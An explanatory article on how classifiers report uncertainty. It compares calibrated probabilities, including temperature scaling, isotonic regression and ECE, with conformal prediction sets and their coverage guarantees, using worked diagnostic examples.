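# Conformal prediction and calibrated probabilities: two ways for a classifier to report uncertainty, and when each is preferable

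## What a predicted probability and a prediction set each say

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several categories, for example a scan to a diagnosis or a message to "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers compute more than a single best label, and they commonly report the extra information as either a probability for each label or a prediction set, which lists the labels that the method does not rule out. Users usually want the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that events with a stated probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building prediction sets that contain the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90 percent.

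Suppose a model that chooses among three diagnoses outputs 0.48 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.12 for C for one patient. A doctor could receive those three numbers, or could instead receive the set {A, B} and be told that sets built this way contain the right diagnosis for at least 90 percent of patients.

### Softmax outputs and frequencies

A probabilistic classifier gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. In a neural network the last layer produces one unrestricted number per label, a logit, and the softmax function converts the K logits z into the final output:

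p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the logits for our patient are 1.386, 1.204 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 3.33 and 1, which add up to 8.33. Dividing each by the total gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12.

This arithmetic does not take into account how many patients have A. Doubling every logit makes softmax return 0.569, 0.395 and 0.036. The order is the same and the sum is still 1, but the two versions cannot both be right about how often patients like this one have A. Penso (2025) writes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that the output has the mathematical form of a distribution but need not be the true one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call such numbers "pseudo-probabilities".

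### Calibration

What would make 0.48 a probability in the frequency sense is a fact about many patients. For a yes-or-no question, write Y = 1 if the event happens and p̂ for the model's number. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration for diagnosis A means that, among all patients for whom the model gives A a probability of 0.48, 48 percent have A.

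The idea comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, but *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traced parts of the reasoning further back. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the outcomes and found that rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 (*Probability forecasting in meteorology*), and *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

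*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition of calibration: of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. One attraction for Dawid was that calibration can be checked by sorting days by forecast and counting how often it rained, without settling the "true" probability of rain on any given day. Because it checks only these frequencies, calibration is a weak test. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would pass it, but these forecasts would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

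With more than two labels there is a choice about what to count. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, looked only at the top label, and much of machine learning has followed them: among cases where the largest number is 0.48, the label that carries it should be right 48 percent of the time. A stricter version, which Pavlovic (2025) sets out in *Understanding Model Calibration*, conditions on the whole vector of numbers q:

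P(Y = k | p̂(X) = q) = q_k, for every label k and every vector q.

Imagine 100 patients who all get 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, and suppose that 48 of them have A, 12 have B and 40 have C. The top label is perfectly calibrated on this group. The numbers for B and C are badly off, though, and a doctor who ruled out A and then tested for B would usually be testing for the wrong disease. (There is also class-wise calibration, which applies the yes-or-no definition to each label separately. It is weaker than the whole-vector version.)

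### Log loss, the Brier score and ECE

Nobody can check calibration on one patient. Two standard penalties do apply to a single forecast, once the diagnosis comes in.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. If our patient has A, the loss is −ln 0.48 = 0.73. If the patient has C, it is −ln 0.12 = 2.12. The Brier score is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. For A that gives (0.48 − 1)² + 0.40² + 0.12² = 0.44, and for C it gives 1.16. The score ranges from 0 to 2, though in two-label problems many papers keep only one of the two terms, which halves it. Both penalties are averaged over all cases. In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19, while forecasting the observed frequency of 0.3 every day would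 have scored 0.42.

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules, so only the true probabilities give the lowest average penalty. Brier noted that a forecaster gains nothing by stating unjustified zeros and ones. Suppose that 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 are the true frequencies of A, B and C among patients like ours. A forecaster who states them gets an average Brier score of 0.595. One who predicts A with certainty averages 1.04, and their log loss becomes infinite as soon as one such patient has B or C.

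These scores mix two things, since they reward a model for telling patients apart as well as for being calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an attempt to measure calibration by itself. Sort n cases into bins B_m by their top probability. In each bin, take the gap between the average stated probability (conf) and the share of correct labels (acc), then average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

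ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Pavlovic calculates the ECE for nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using five bins of equal width. Two pictures have confidences between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.545, and one of their predicted labels is right. Four fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6875 and three labels right. The last three are above 0.8, with an average of 0.867 and two labels right. The ECE is therefore (2/9)(0.045) + (4/9)(0.0625) + (3/9)(0.2) = 0.104.

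If the same nine predictions are divided into ten bins, the ECE becomes 0.176, or 0.236 if the one at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of the two bins it borders. Nine cases make only a toy example, but the ECE's dependence on binning is a standing criticism of the measure on real data too.

ECE also has the weakness that Dawid saw in calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ranked 21 classifiers on real tabular data. A baseline that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies had the best average rank on an overall index derived from ECE. A low ECE therefore means little without the log loss or Brier score.

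Classification networks commonly minimise log loss in training, but this does not by itself make their outputs calibrated. True probabilities minimise the average log loss over a whole population, whereas a network trains on a finite sample. Guo and colleagues described how a large network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence. In 2017 they measured an ECE of 16.5 percent for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, and the network's confidence was well above its accuracy.

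That older finding of overconfidence no longer holds for every model. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image models are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2 percent of test pictures correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its stated confidence was too low. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual fault. It seems safest to assume that a raw softmax output is somewhat wrong, without assuming it is too high or too low. Post-hoc calibration aims to remove this error by using held-out labelled cases to adjust a trained model's probabilities.

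### Prediction sets and coverage

For a prediction set the guarantee concerns the list as a whole. Write C(X) for the set that a method returns for a case X. The user picks an error rate α, and conformal prediction ensures that

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α.

This is marginal coverage. With α = 0.1, on average at least 90 percent of patients will have their true diagnosis on their list. "Marginal" means that the average is taken over all patients and over the random draw of the labelled cases used to build the sets. The formula above does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is coverage within one group of patients or among patients with a particular set of features.

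A program that printed {A, B, C} for everybody would reach 100 percent coverage, so prediction sets are also judged on efficiency, which is how small they are at a given coverage. If four patients receive {A}, {A, B}, {B} and {A, B, C}, the average size is 1.75, and two of the sets are singletons, with exactly one label. A method with the same coverage and an average size of 1.4 would be more efficient. Hullman and colleagues add that set size should ideally vary with difficulty, so that a large set signals a hard case.

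The guarantee requires calibration data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. Despite their name, conformal prediction uses these cases to set a threshold, not to calibrate probabilities. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though those draws are not independent. Last year's patients at one clinic and a new patient at a clinic with a different mix of diseases generally are not exchangeable.

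The coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the prediction sets get larger. Hullman and colleagues note that the training data may also come from a different source than the calibration data.

The approach goes back to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (1998), although their method did not yet output sets. They worked with two labels and a support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a few training cases, called support vectors. For each new case, they tried both labels and counted the support vectors each time. Their "confidence" in a prediction was one minus the fraction of cases that were support vectors under the rejected label. They proved that the chance of a wrong prediction with a confidence of 1 − ε or more is at most ε, provided the cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

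Choosing labels to maximise this confidence reduced accuracy. In a test on handwritten 2s and 7s, Gammerman and colleagues counted five errors in 100 with this method, against one for the ordinary support-vector machine. So they used the ordinary machine to make the prediction and attached their confidence measure to it.

### One classifier, two reports

Conformal methods work on top of an existing classifier. They give each label a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the label fits the case. For a neural network, the simplest score is 1 minus the label's softmax output. The prediction set includes every label whose score does not exceed a threshold computed from calibration data. If that threshold is 0.70, for example, the set includes every label with a softmax output of at least 0.30.

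| Diagnosis | Model's number p | Nonconformity score 1 − p | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |

The whole table follows from the second column and one threshold. Penso accordingly treats confidence calibration and conformal prediction as two approaches to calibrating the same network, and Hullman and colleagues typically assume that the softmax values have been calibrated post hoc before the conformal step. So the two camps usually disagree about what to give the decision-maker and which guarantee should come with it, rather than about which model to use.

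A doctor who sees only {A, B} cannot tell which of the two is more likely. A patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for A, B and C would get the same set, and so would a patient with 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, for whom B is more likely than A. The doctor also cannot see that C had a probability of 0.12, which could matter a great deal if C is fatal when untreated.

The three probabilities include all of this information, but 0.48 can be read as a 48 percent chance only if a check against outcomes supports it, and Guo and colleagues point out that perfect calibration is impossible in practice. The probabilities also come without a cut-off, so the doctor has to decide whether a diagnosis at 0.12 deserves a further test.

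The 90 percent coverage of a prediction set is an average over all patients, easy and hard cases together, so the set {A, B} does not mean that this patient has a 90 percent chance of having A or B. The chance from the model's probabilities is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. If the whole vector is calibrated, 88 percent of the patients with exactly these three probabilities have A or B, which is consistent with 90 percent coverage across all patients.

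## The case for calibrated probabilities

The doctor in the example still has to decide whether to order a further test for a diagnosis with a probability of 0.12. Advocates of calibrated probabilities think the model should provide the probability and the doctor should judge how harmful each kind of mistake would be, after which the decision follows by arithmetic.

### From a probability to a decision

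Suppose diagnosis C is fatal if untreated. Missing it has a cost C_FN (for "false negative"), and testing a patient who does not have it has a cost C_FP ("false positive"). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the patient has the disease with probability p, testing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not testing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Testing is therefore the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

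p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the threshold is 1/10. Our patient, at 0.12, should have the test even though C is the least likely of the three diagnoses, because the expected loss is 0.88 with the test and 1.08 without it.

With more actions to choose from, the doctor computes each one's expected loss, which is the average of its losses under every diagnosis, weighted by the probability of each diagnosis, and picks the action with the smallest. Suppose the wrong drug has a loss of 10, the right drug 0, and a broad drug with side effects 4 whatever the diagnosis. The expected loss is then 5.2 for the drug for A, 6.0 for the drug for B and 4 for the broad drug, so the doctor picks the broad drug.

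Nothing else about the scan enters these calculations. Hullman and colleagues accordingly describe the probability of each outcome, given what the model has seen, as sufficient for someone who minimises expected loss. (They add a condition, which is that the decision-maker knows nothing relevant that the model does not.)

People who weigh errors differently can also use the same probabilities. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, imagine a company that sells one skin-disease model to many healthcare providers, each with its own treatments and losses. A clinic where a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.25 and would not test our patient for C, though the first clinic would. Neither needs a new model, whereas the set {A, B} would have excluded C for both.

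Probabilities can also be used in ways that a list of labels can't. A clinic with ten appointments can give them to the ten patients with the highest probability of C. A clinic with 200 patients, each with a probability of 0.12, can expect about 24 cases. When new evidence arrives, the clinic can use Bayes' rule to update a patient's probability. A probability of 0.12 means odds of 0.12/0.88 = 0.136. Suppose a blood test is positive in 90 percent of patients with C and in 10 percent of the others, and that these rates hold among patients like ours. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9, raising the probability to 0.55, while a negative result divides them by 9, lowering it to 0.015.

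This argument requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but they need not be each patient's true probability. If 12 percent of the patients with a stated probability of 0.12 have C, then no rule based only on the stated probability can do better than the threshold. In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra proved more generally that predictions of yes-or-no outcomes are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any "swap regret", which is what a user could have gained by consistently choosing a different action whenever a certain prediction came up. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) takes this result as its starting point.

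Zhao and colleagues point to a second benefit. With suitably calibrated predictions, users can work out in advance how much they will lose on average, which matters to a hospital that may never learn which illnesses some of its patients had.

### Four ways to calibrate a model

Three of the common post-hoc methods use the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), or softmax, its counterpart for several labels.

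**Platt scaling** is for yes-or-no questions, and its inventor designed it for support-vector machines. It takes the model's raw score z and returns

q = σ(a·z + b).

The number a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. A computer searches for the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration data.

**Temperature scaling** works with any number of labels and has just one adjustable number, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before applying softmax:

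q_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Take the version of our model with doubled logits, 2.772, 2.408 and 0, which gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.569, 0.395 and 0.036. Suppose the calibration data contain 100 patients with exactly these logits, of whom 48 have A, 40 have B and 12 have C. At T = 1, which changes nothing, the average log loss is 1.042. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, and the loss falls to 0.973. At T = 3 they become 0.438, 0.388 and 0.174, and the loss rises again to 0.985. So the method settles on T = 2. (Real calibration cases all have different logits, and T is then a compromise between them.)

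With the correction, the first clinic tests all 100 patients, at a cost of 88. Before it, C had a probability of 0.036, below the threshold of 0.1, so the clinic would have tested none of them, and the 12 misses would have cost 108.

A temperature above 1 lowers a model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should not mean a lower probability. It sorts the n calibration cases by score and finds the values q that minimise

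Σ_i (q_i − y_i)², subject to q_1 ≤ q_2 ≤ … ≤ q_n,

where y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose five cases, from the lowest score to the highest, had the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both their average, and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The fitted curve is a staircase. It can take almost any rising shape, but with few data it can also produce unjustified zeros and ones, as it does here. Venn–Abers predictors build on isotonic regression and add a guarantee.

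**Beta calibration** starts from a probability p and returns

q = σ(a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c), with a and b not negative.

If a = b, this is Platt scaling applied to the logit of p. Letting a and b differ allows the method to correct probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1. For example, a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0 raise 0.01 to 0.09 but leave 0.99 at 0.99, which would suit a model whose probabilities are too low near 0 but accurate near 1.

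Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration calibrate the probability of one event at a time. For several labels, the usual approach is to calibrate each label against all the others, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

### Neural networks from 2017 to 2026

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. They noted that a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, but by 2017 most of the image and text models they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, or used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restrains overfitting. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss got worse, which means the network was learning to pick better labels at the expense of its probabilities.

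Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, but it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. Matrix scaling, a related but more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.5 percent.

Newer models have a different problem. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) cites a 2021 study which argued that the networks of that year were in fact calibrated, and by 2025 Hekler and colleagues were finding the underconfidence described earlier. The same correction still helps:

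| Model and test data | Source | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues, 2017 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues, 2017 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The two studies binned their cases differently, so only the before-and-after comparisons within a row are valid. The best method also depends on the data. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Hekler and colleagues got lower errors from isotonic regression and a spline method than from temperature scaling. On four medical image collections, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, although on three of the four no method helped as much as it had on ImageNet.

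Some models may not need a separate calibration step. In *Random forest calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) compared calibration methods for random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. A forest with well-chosen settings, especially tree depth, matched or beat the dedicated methods.

### The missing guarantee

The main objection to calibrated probabilities is that the popular methods for producing them have no guarantee like conformal prediction's theorem, which holds for any model and a finite number of calibration cases. A low ECE on last year's test set is encouraging, but it only measures calibration on that data.

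In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that Platt scaling and temperature scaling cannot guarantee, for every model and every distribution of data, that calibration error shrinks to zero as calibration data accumulate.

Calibration is hard to verify for these methods because they can output any value in a continuous range. If one patient gets 0.4812, the next gets 0.4813, and no value ever repeats, the calibration data contain at most one outcome for each value. If every patient with a value near 0.48 has a 48 percent chance of the disease, the model is calibrated. But the data would look the same if each exact value had a fixed outcome, with 48 percent of the values on the ill side. Everyone at 0.4812 might be ill and everyone at 0.4813 healthy, and the model would be badly wrong at every value.

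The second world is bizarre, and users can dismiss it by assuming that similar scores go with similar risks. I expect most would happily do so, but this is an assumption about the data that conformal prediction does not need.

Checking the whole vector of probabilities also becomes harder with more labels, because it requires grouping patients who received the same vector, and the number of possible vectors grows rapidly. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors for two labels, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. At 100 patients per vector, five labels would take about 100,000 labelled cases. The steps must also be finer as labels are added, because each label's typical probability gets smaller.

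Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that any statistical method needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of labels just to distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated.

### Weaker promises that can be kept

Defenders of calibrated probabilities reply that users rarely need the full property, and that weaker versions do come with guarantees.

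The simplest step is to replace the continuous range of outputs with a few values. Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by score and gives every new case the observed frequency in its bin. Each output value is then estimated from many outcomes, so ordinary sampling theory applies. For example, with 1,000 independent cases in a bin, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed frequency within 0.043 of the true one with at least 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution. Gupta and colleagues showed that binning gives a distribution-free calibration guarantee of this kind.

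The drawback of binning is that everyone in a bin gets the same probability, so the model can no longer rank them. This loss is noticeable in practice. In the large benchmark reported in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), smooth methods clearly outperformed binning. At present, users have to choose between smooth methods, which have performed better, and binning, which has the stronger theoretical guarantee.

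With several labels, one can ask for calibration of the top label only. The usual version of this is weaker than it sounds. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two equally common types of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for the first type and disease 2 for the second, both with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20 percent of the first type and all of the second. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because it is right for 60 percent of patients overall, even though its confidence is off by 0.4 for each type.

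Gupta and Ramdas therefore require the confidence to be right among patients given both the same predicted disease and the same confidence. They do this by binning separately for each predicted label, again without assumptions about the distribution. The number of bins then grows linearly with the number of labels instead of exponentially.

A top-label guarantee does not help a doctor who is worried about C. Class-wise calibration covers C by itself, but it does not guarantee calibration for groups of labels. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a model whose probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated, though their sum may still be a poor estimate of the chance that the picture shows a cat or a dog. They instead propose a property that makes such sums approximately calibrated for every group of labels. For a fixed tolerance, the data and computing time needed to check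 this property grow only polynomially with the number of labels.

Zhao and colleagues require predictions to be trustworthy only for users with a limited number of actions to choose from, because users usually have only a handful. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of labels and actions. Gopalan and colleagues later argued that, even with enough data, the computation is probably intractable in general.

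One can also keep the whole vector and measure the error more leniently. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) raise the error of each bin and label to a power greater than 1, add the results, and take the corresponding root. With squares, the number of cases needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, and only logarithmically with the number of labels. But small errors in rare predictions then add very little to the total. A thousand errors of 0.0002 add up to an ECE of 0.2, but the root of their summed squares is about 0.006.

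Multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it can be achieved efficiently for any collection of groups that are not too small. The method repeatedly searches for a group in which some prediction is miscalibrated and corrects it there. Multicalibration provides a stronger guarantee than ordinary calibration, at least for yes-or-no questions. Hullman and colleagues consider its data requirements impractical when the number of labels is moderately large.

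### What a small calibration error costs

Slightly miscalibrated probabilities can still be useful for making decisions. *U-Calibration* (2023) showed that predictions with low calibration error give low regret to every user who trusts them, whatever their payoffs, as long as those payoffs are bounded. Regret here means the shortfall against the best single action.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) sharpens this result for yes-or-no outcomes. It compares what a user earns by trusting the stated probabilities with what the user would earn by first replacing each one with the observed frequency. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest loss over all decision problems lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. An ECE of 0.02 therefore guarantees that no user loses more than 0.04 per decision on average from miscalibration.

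Many users lose far less. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster predicts a 40 percent chance of rain on half of the days and 60 percent on the rest. It rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change that decision. Someone with a threshold of 30 percent does lose something, because they carry an umbrella on the days with a 40 percent forecast, when the chance of rain is only 20 percent.

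The 100 patients with doubled logits fall in between. The model gave C a probability of 0.036 when its frequency was 0.12, an error of 0.084, so the bound is 0.17. The clinic's actual loss was 20 per 100 patients, or 0.2 each. Dividing by 9, so that the worst outcome has a loss of 1, gives 0.022.

This bound uses the true ECE of the probability that the user acts on, which published figures may not give. Gupta and Ramdas note that estimates from binned data tend to be too low, and most papers report the ECE of the top label. In the earlier example, the top label was perfectly calibrated, but 40 of the 100 patients had C despite a stated probability of 0.12. A clinic with a threshold of 0.25 for C would test none of them and miss all 40 cases.

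## The case for conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction guarantees that the user's chosen error rate holds on average for any classifier, any distribution and any number of calibration cases, provided only that the data are exchangeable. The popular ways of calibrating probabilities lack this guarantee.

In *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, Araz and Spannowsky (2025) argue for conformal prediction in particle physics, where researchers often treat a classifier's output as a calibrated probability and apply a fixed cut-off to it. They want physicists to make a conformal step standard in these analyses and to report coverage and average set size alongside the usual performance figures.

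### Split conformal prediction

Most users run a version called split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it roughly like this:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the labelled data and keep n other cases as calibration data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), such as 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for label y.
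3. Compute the score of every calibration case with its true label.
4. Sort these n scores. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new case x, list every label with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

Suppose a clinic has 19 calibration patients and picks α = 0.1. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46, 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.69, 0.75, 0.86.

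The patient at 0.02 had a diagnosis to which the model gave a probability of 0.98. For the patient at 0.86, the model gave the true diagnosis only 0.14. The 18th score is 0.75, so from now on every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25 goes on the list:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | {A} |
| 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 | {A, B} |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | {A, B, C} |

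With only eight calibration patients, k would be 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite and every patient gets the full list, which is valid but useless. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration patients for an error rate of 10 percent and at least 99 for 1 percent.

### Why the coverage holds

For the proof, let S_new be the new patient's score with the true diagnosis, which the clinic doesn't know yet. The prediction set contains the true diagnosis exactly when S_new ≤ q̂.

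The classifier learned from other patients, so the score is one fixed function applied in the same way to the 19 calibration patients and the new one. If the patients are exchangeable, their scores are too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and let R be the rank of S_new among all n + 1 scores, with 1 for the smallest. Since every order of the scores is equally likely, R is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1, and

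P(R ≤ k) = k / (n + 1).

It remains to connect the rank to the threshold. If S_new is below the k-th smallest calibration score, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so R ≤ k. If S_new is above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are smaller and R is at least k + 1. So the set contains the true label exactly when R ≤ k, and its coverage is k/(n + 1). Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this gives both bounds:

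1 − α ≤ P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The clinic's coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90 percent. With 1,000 calibration patients it would be between 90 and 90.1 percent.

The proof also shows why the formula uses n + 1. With ten calibration patients and a 90 percent target, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, for a coverage of 10/11. The ninth smallest score covers nine of the ten calibration patients, but a new patient would fall at or below it with a probability of only 9/11, or 82 percent.

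If some scores are equal, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound can fail. If all scores are equal, every list contains every label and coverage is 100 percent. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a version that breaks ties at random and has an error rate of exactly α.

The argument holds even if the classifier is poor or if similar scores, such as 0.4812 and 0.4813, carry very different risks.

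Another way to see the result is to imagine knowing all 20 patients and their diagnoses, but not which patient is the new one. Under exchangeability, each patient is equally likely to be the new one. In *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, Barber and Tibshirani (2025) derive many variants of the method from this idea of partial information, including some for data that are not exchangeable.

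### How many calibration cases to use

The 90 percent is also an average over the samples of calibration patients that the clinic could have drawn. Once the clinic has drawn its sample, the threshold is fixed, and the long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 90 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), if the first parameter is a whole number.

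For the clinic, the distribution of coverage is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.065. There is about an 8 percent chance that the 19 calibration patients give coverage below 80 percent. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation is below 0.01. I would therefore use a calibration set of 19 only in textbook examples.

A user who wants more assurance can run the method at a stricter error rate. Vovk proves that, with independent cases, subtracting √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) from the target error rate meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of calibration cases. For 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, the amount to subtract is 0.039. If the target error rate is 0.1, running the method at α = 0.061 gives at least 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence.

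### Conformal p-values

The same sets can come from a p-value for each label:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

This measures how unusual the new patient would look among the calibration patients if y were the true diagnosis. The prediction set contains the labels with p(y) > α.

For the patient with probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 for A, B and C, the scores are 0.52, 0.60 and 0.88. Five of the 19 calibration scores are at least 0.52, so A has a p-value of 6/20 = 0.30. Four are at least 0.60, so B has a p-value of 5/20 = 0.25. None is as high as 0.88, so C has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05 and stays off the list.

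These p-values show how close each diagnosis came to exclusion, which the set alone does not. They are not probabilities of the diagnoses, and here they add up to only 0.60. Conformal prediction guarantees that the true label has a p-value of α or less in at most a fraction α of cases. A doctor who looks at the p-values first and then picks an α to get a convenient set loses this guarantee.

### Full conformal prediction

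Split conformal prediction uses some of the labelled data to train the classifier and the rest to set the threshold, whereas full conformal prediction uses all of the data for both.

It can't simply compute the scores on the training cases, because a model usually fits the cases it has learned from better than new ones. The new patient's score would tend to be higher than the others, and the sets would miss too often. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding the new patient to the training data. Since nobody knows the diagnosis, it tries each one in turn:

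1. Give the new patient a provisional label y.
2. Train the model on all n + 1 cases and compute all n + 1 scores.
3. Keep y if the new patient's score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the other n, with k as before.

If y is the true diagnosis and the training algorithm does not depend on the order of the cases, the model treats all n + 1 patients alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the proof holds. Gammerman and colleagues' 1998 method, which tried both labels for each new digit, was an early form of this approach.

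Full conformal prediction takes much more computing time than split conformal prediction. With three diagnoses and 1,000 new patients, it trains 3,000 models instead of one, which rules it out for most large networks. It can be worthwhile with a small dataset and a model that is quick to train, because a model that learns from more data tends to produce smaller sets. Split conformal prediction also has a guarantee for the calibration data actually drawn, the Beta result above. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that full conformal prediction cannot have a general guarantee of this kind.

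### What a miscalibrated model costs

A made-up example shows how a bad model makes the sets larger without breaking coverage.

Half of a hospital's patients are easy to diagnose and half are hard. Two models both rank diagnosis A as the most likely for every patient, so they are equally accurate. The first model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the diagnoses in each group. The second model is slightly underconfident on the easy patients and far too confident on the hard ones. The hospital wants 90 percent coverage and has plenty of calibration data. It uses 1 − p as the conformal score, where p is the probability the model assigns to a diagnosis.

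| | Easy patients | Hard patients |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies of A, B and C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.14 |
| Set from the calibrated model | {A} | {A, B} |
| Numbers from the miscalibrated model | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Set from the miscalibrated model | {A, B, C} | {A, B} |

Listing only A for every patient covers 74 percent of them. The calibrated model's next-highest probability is 0.36, for B among the hard patients. Lowering the cut-off to 0.36 adds B to their sets, which raises coverage to 92 percent and the average set size to 1.5.

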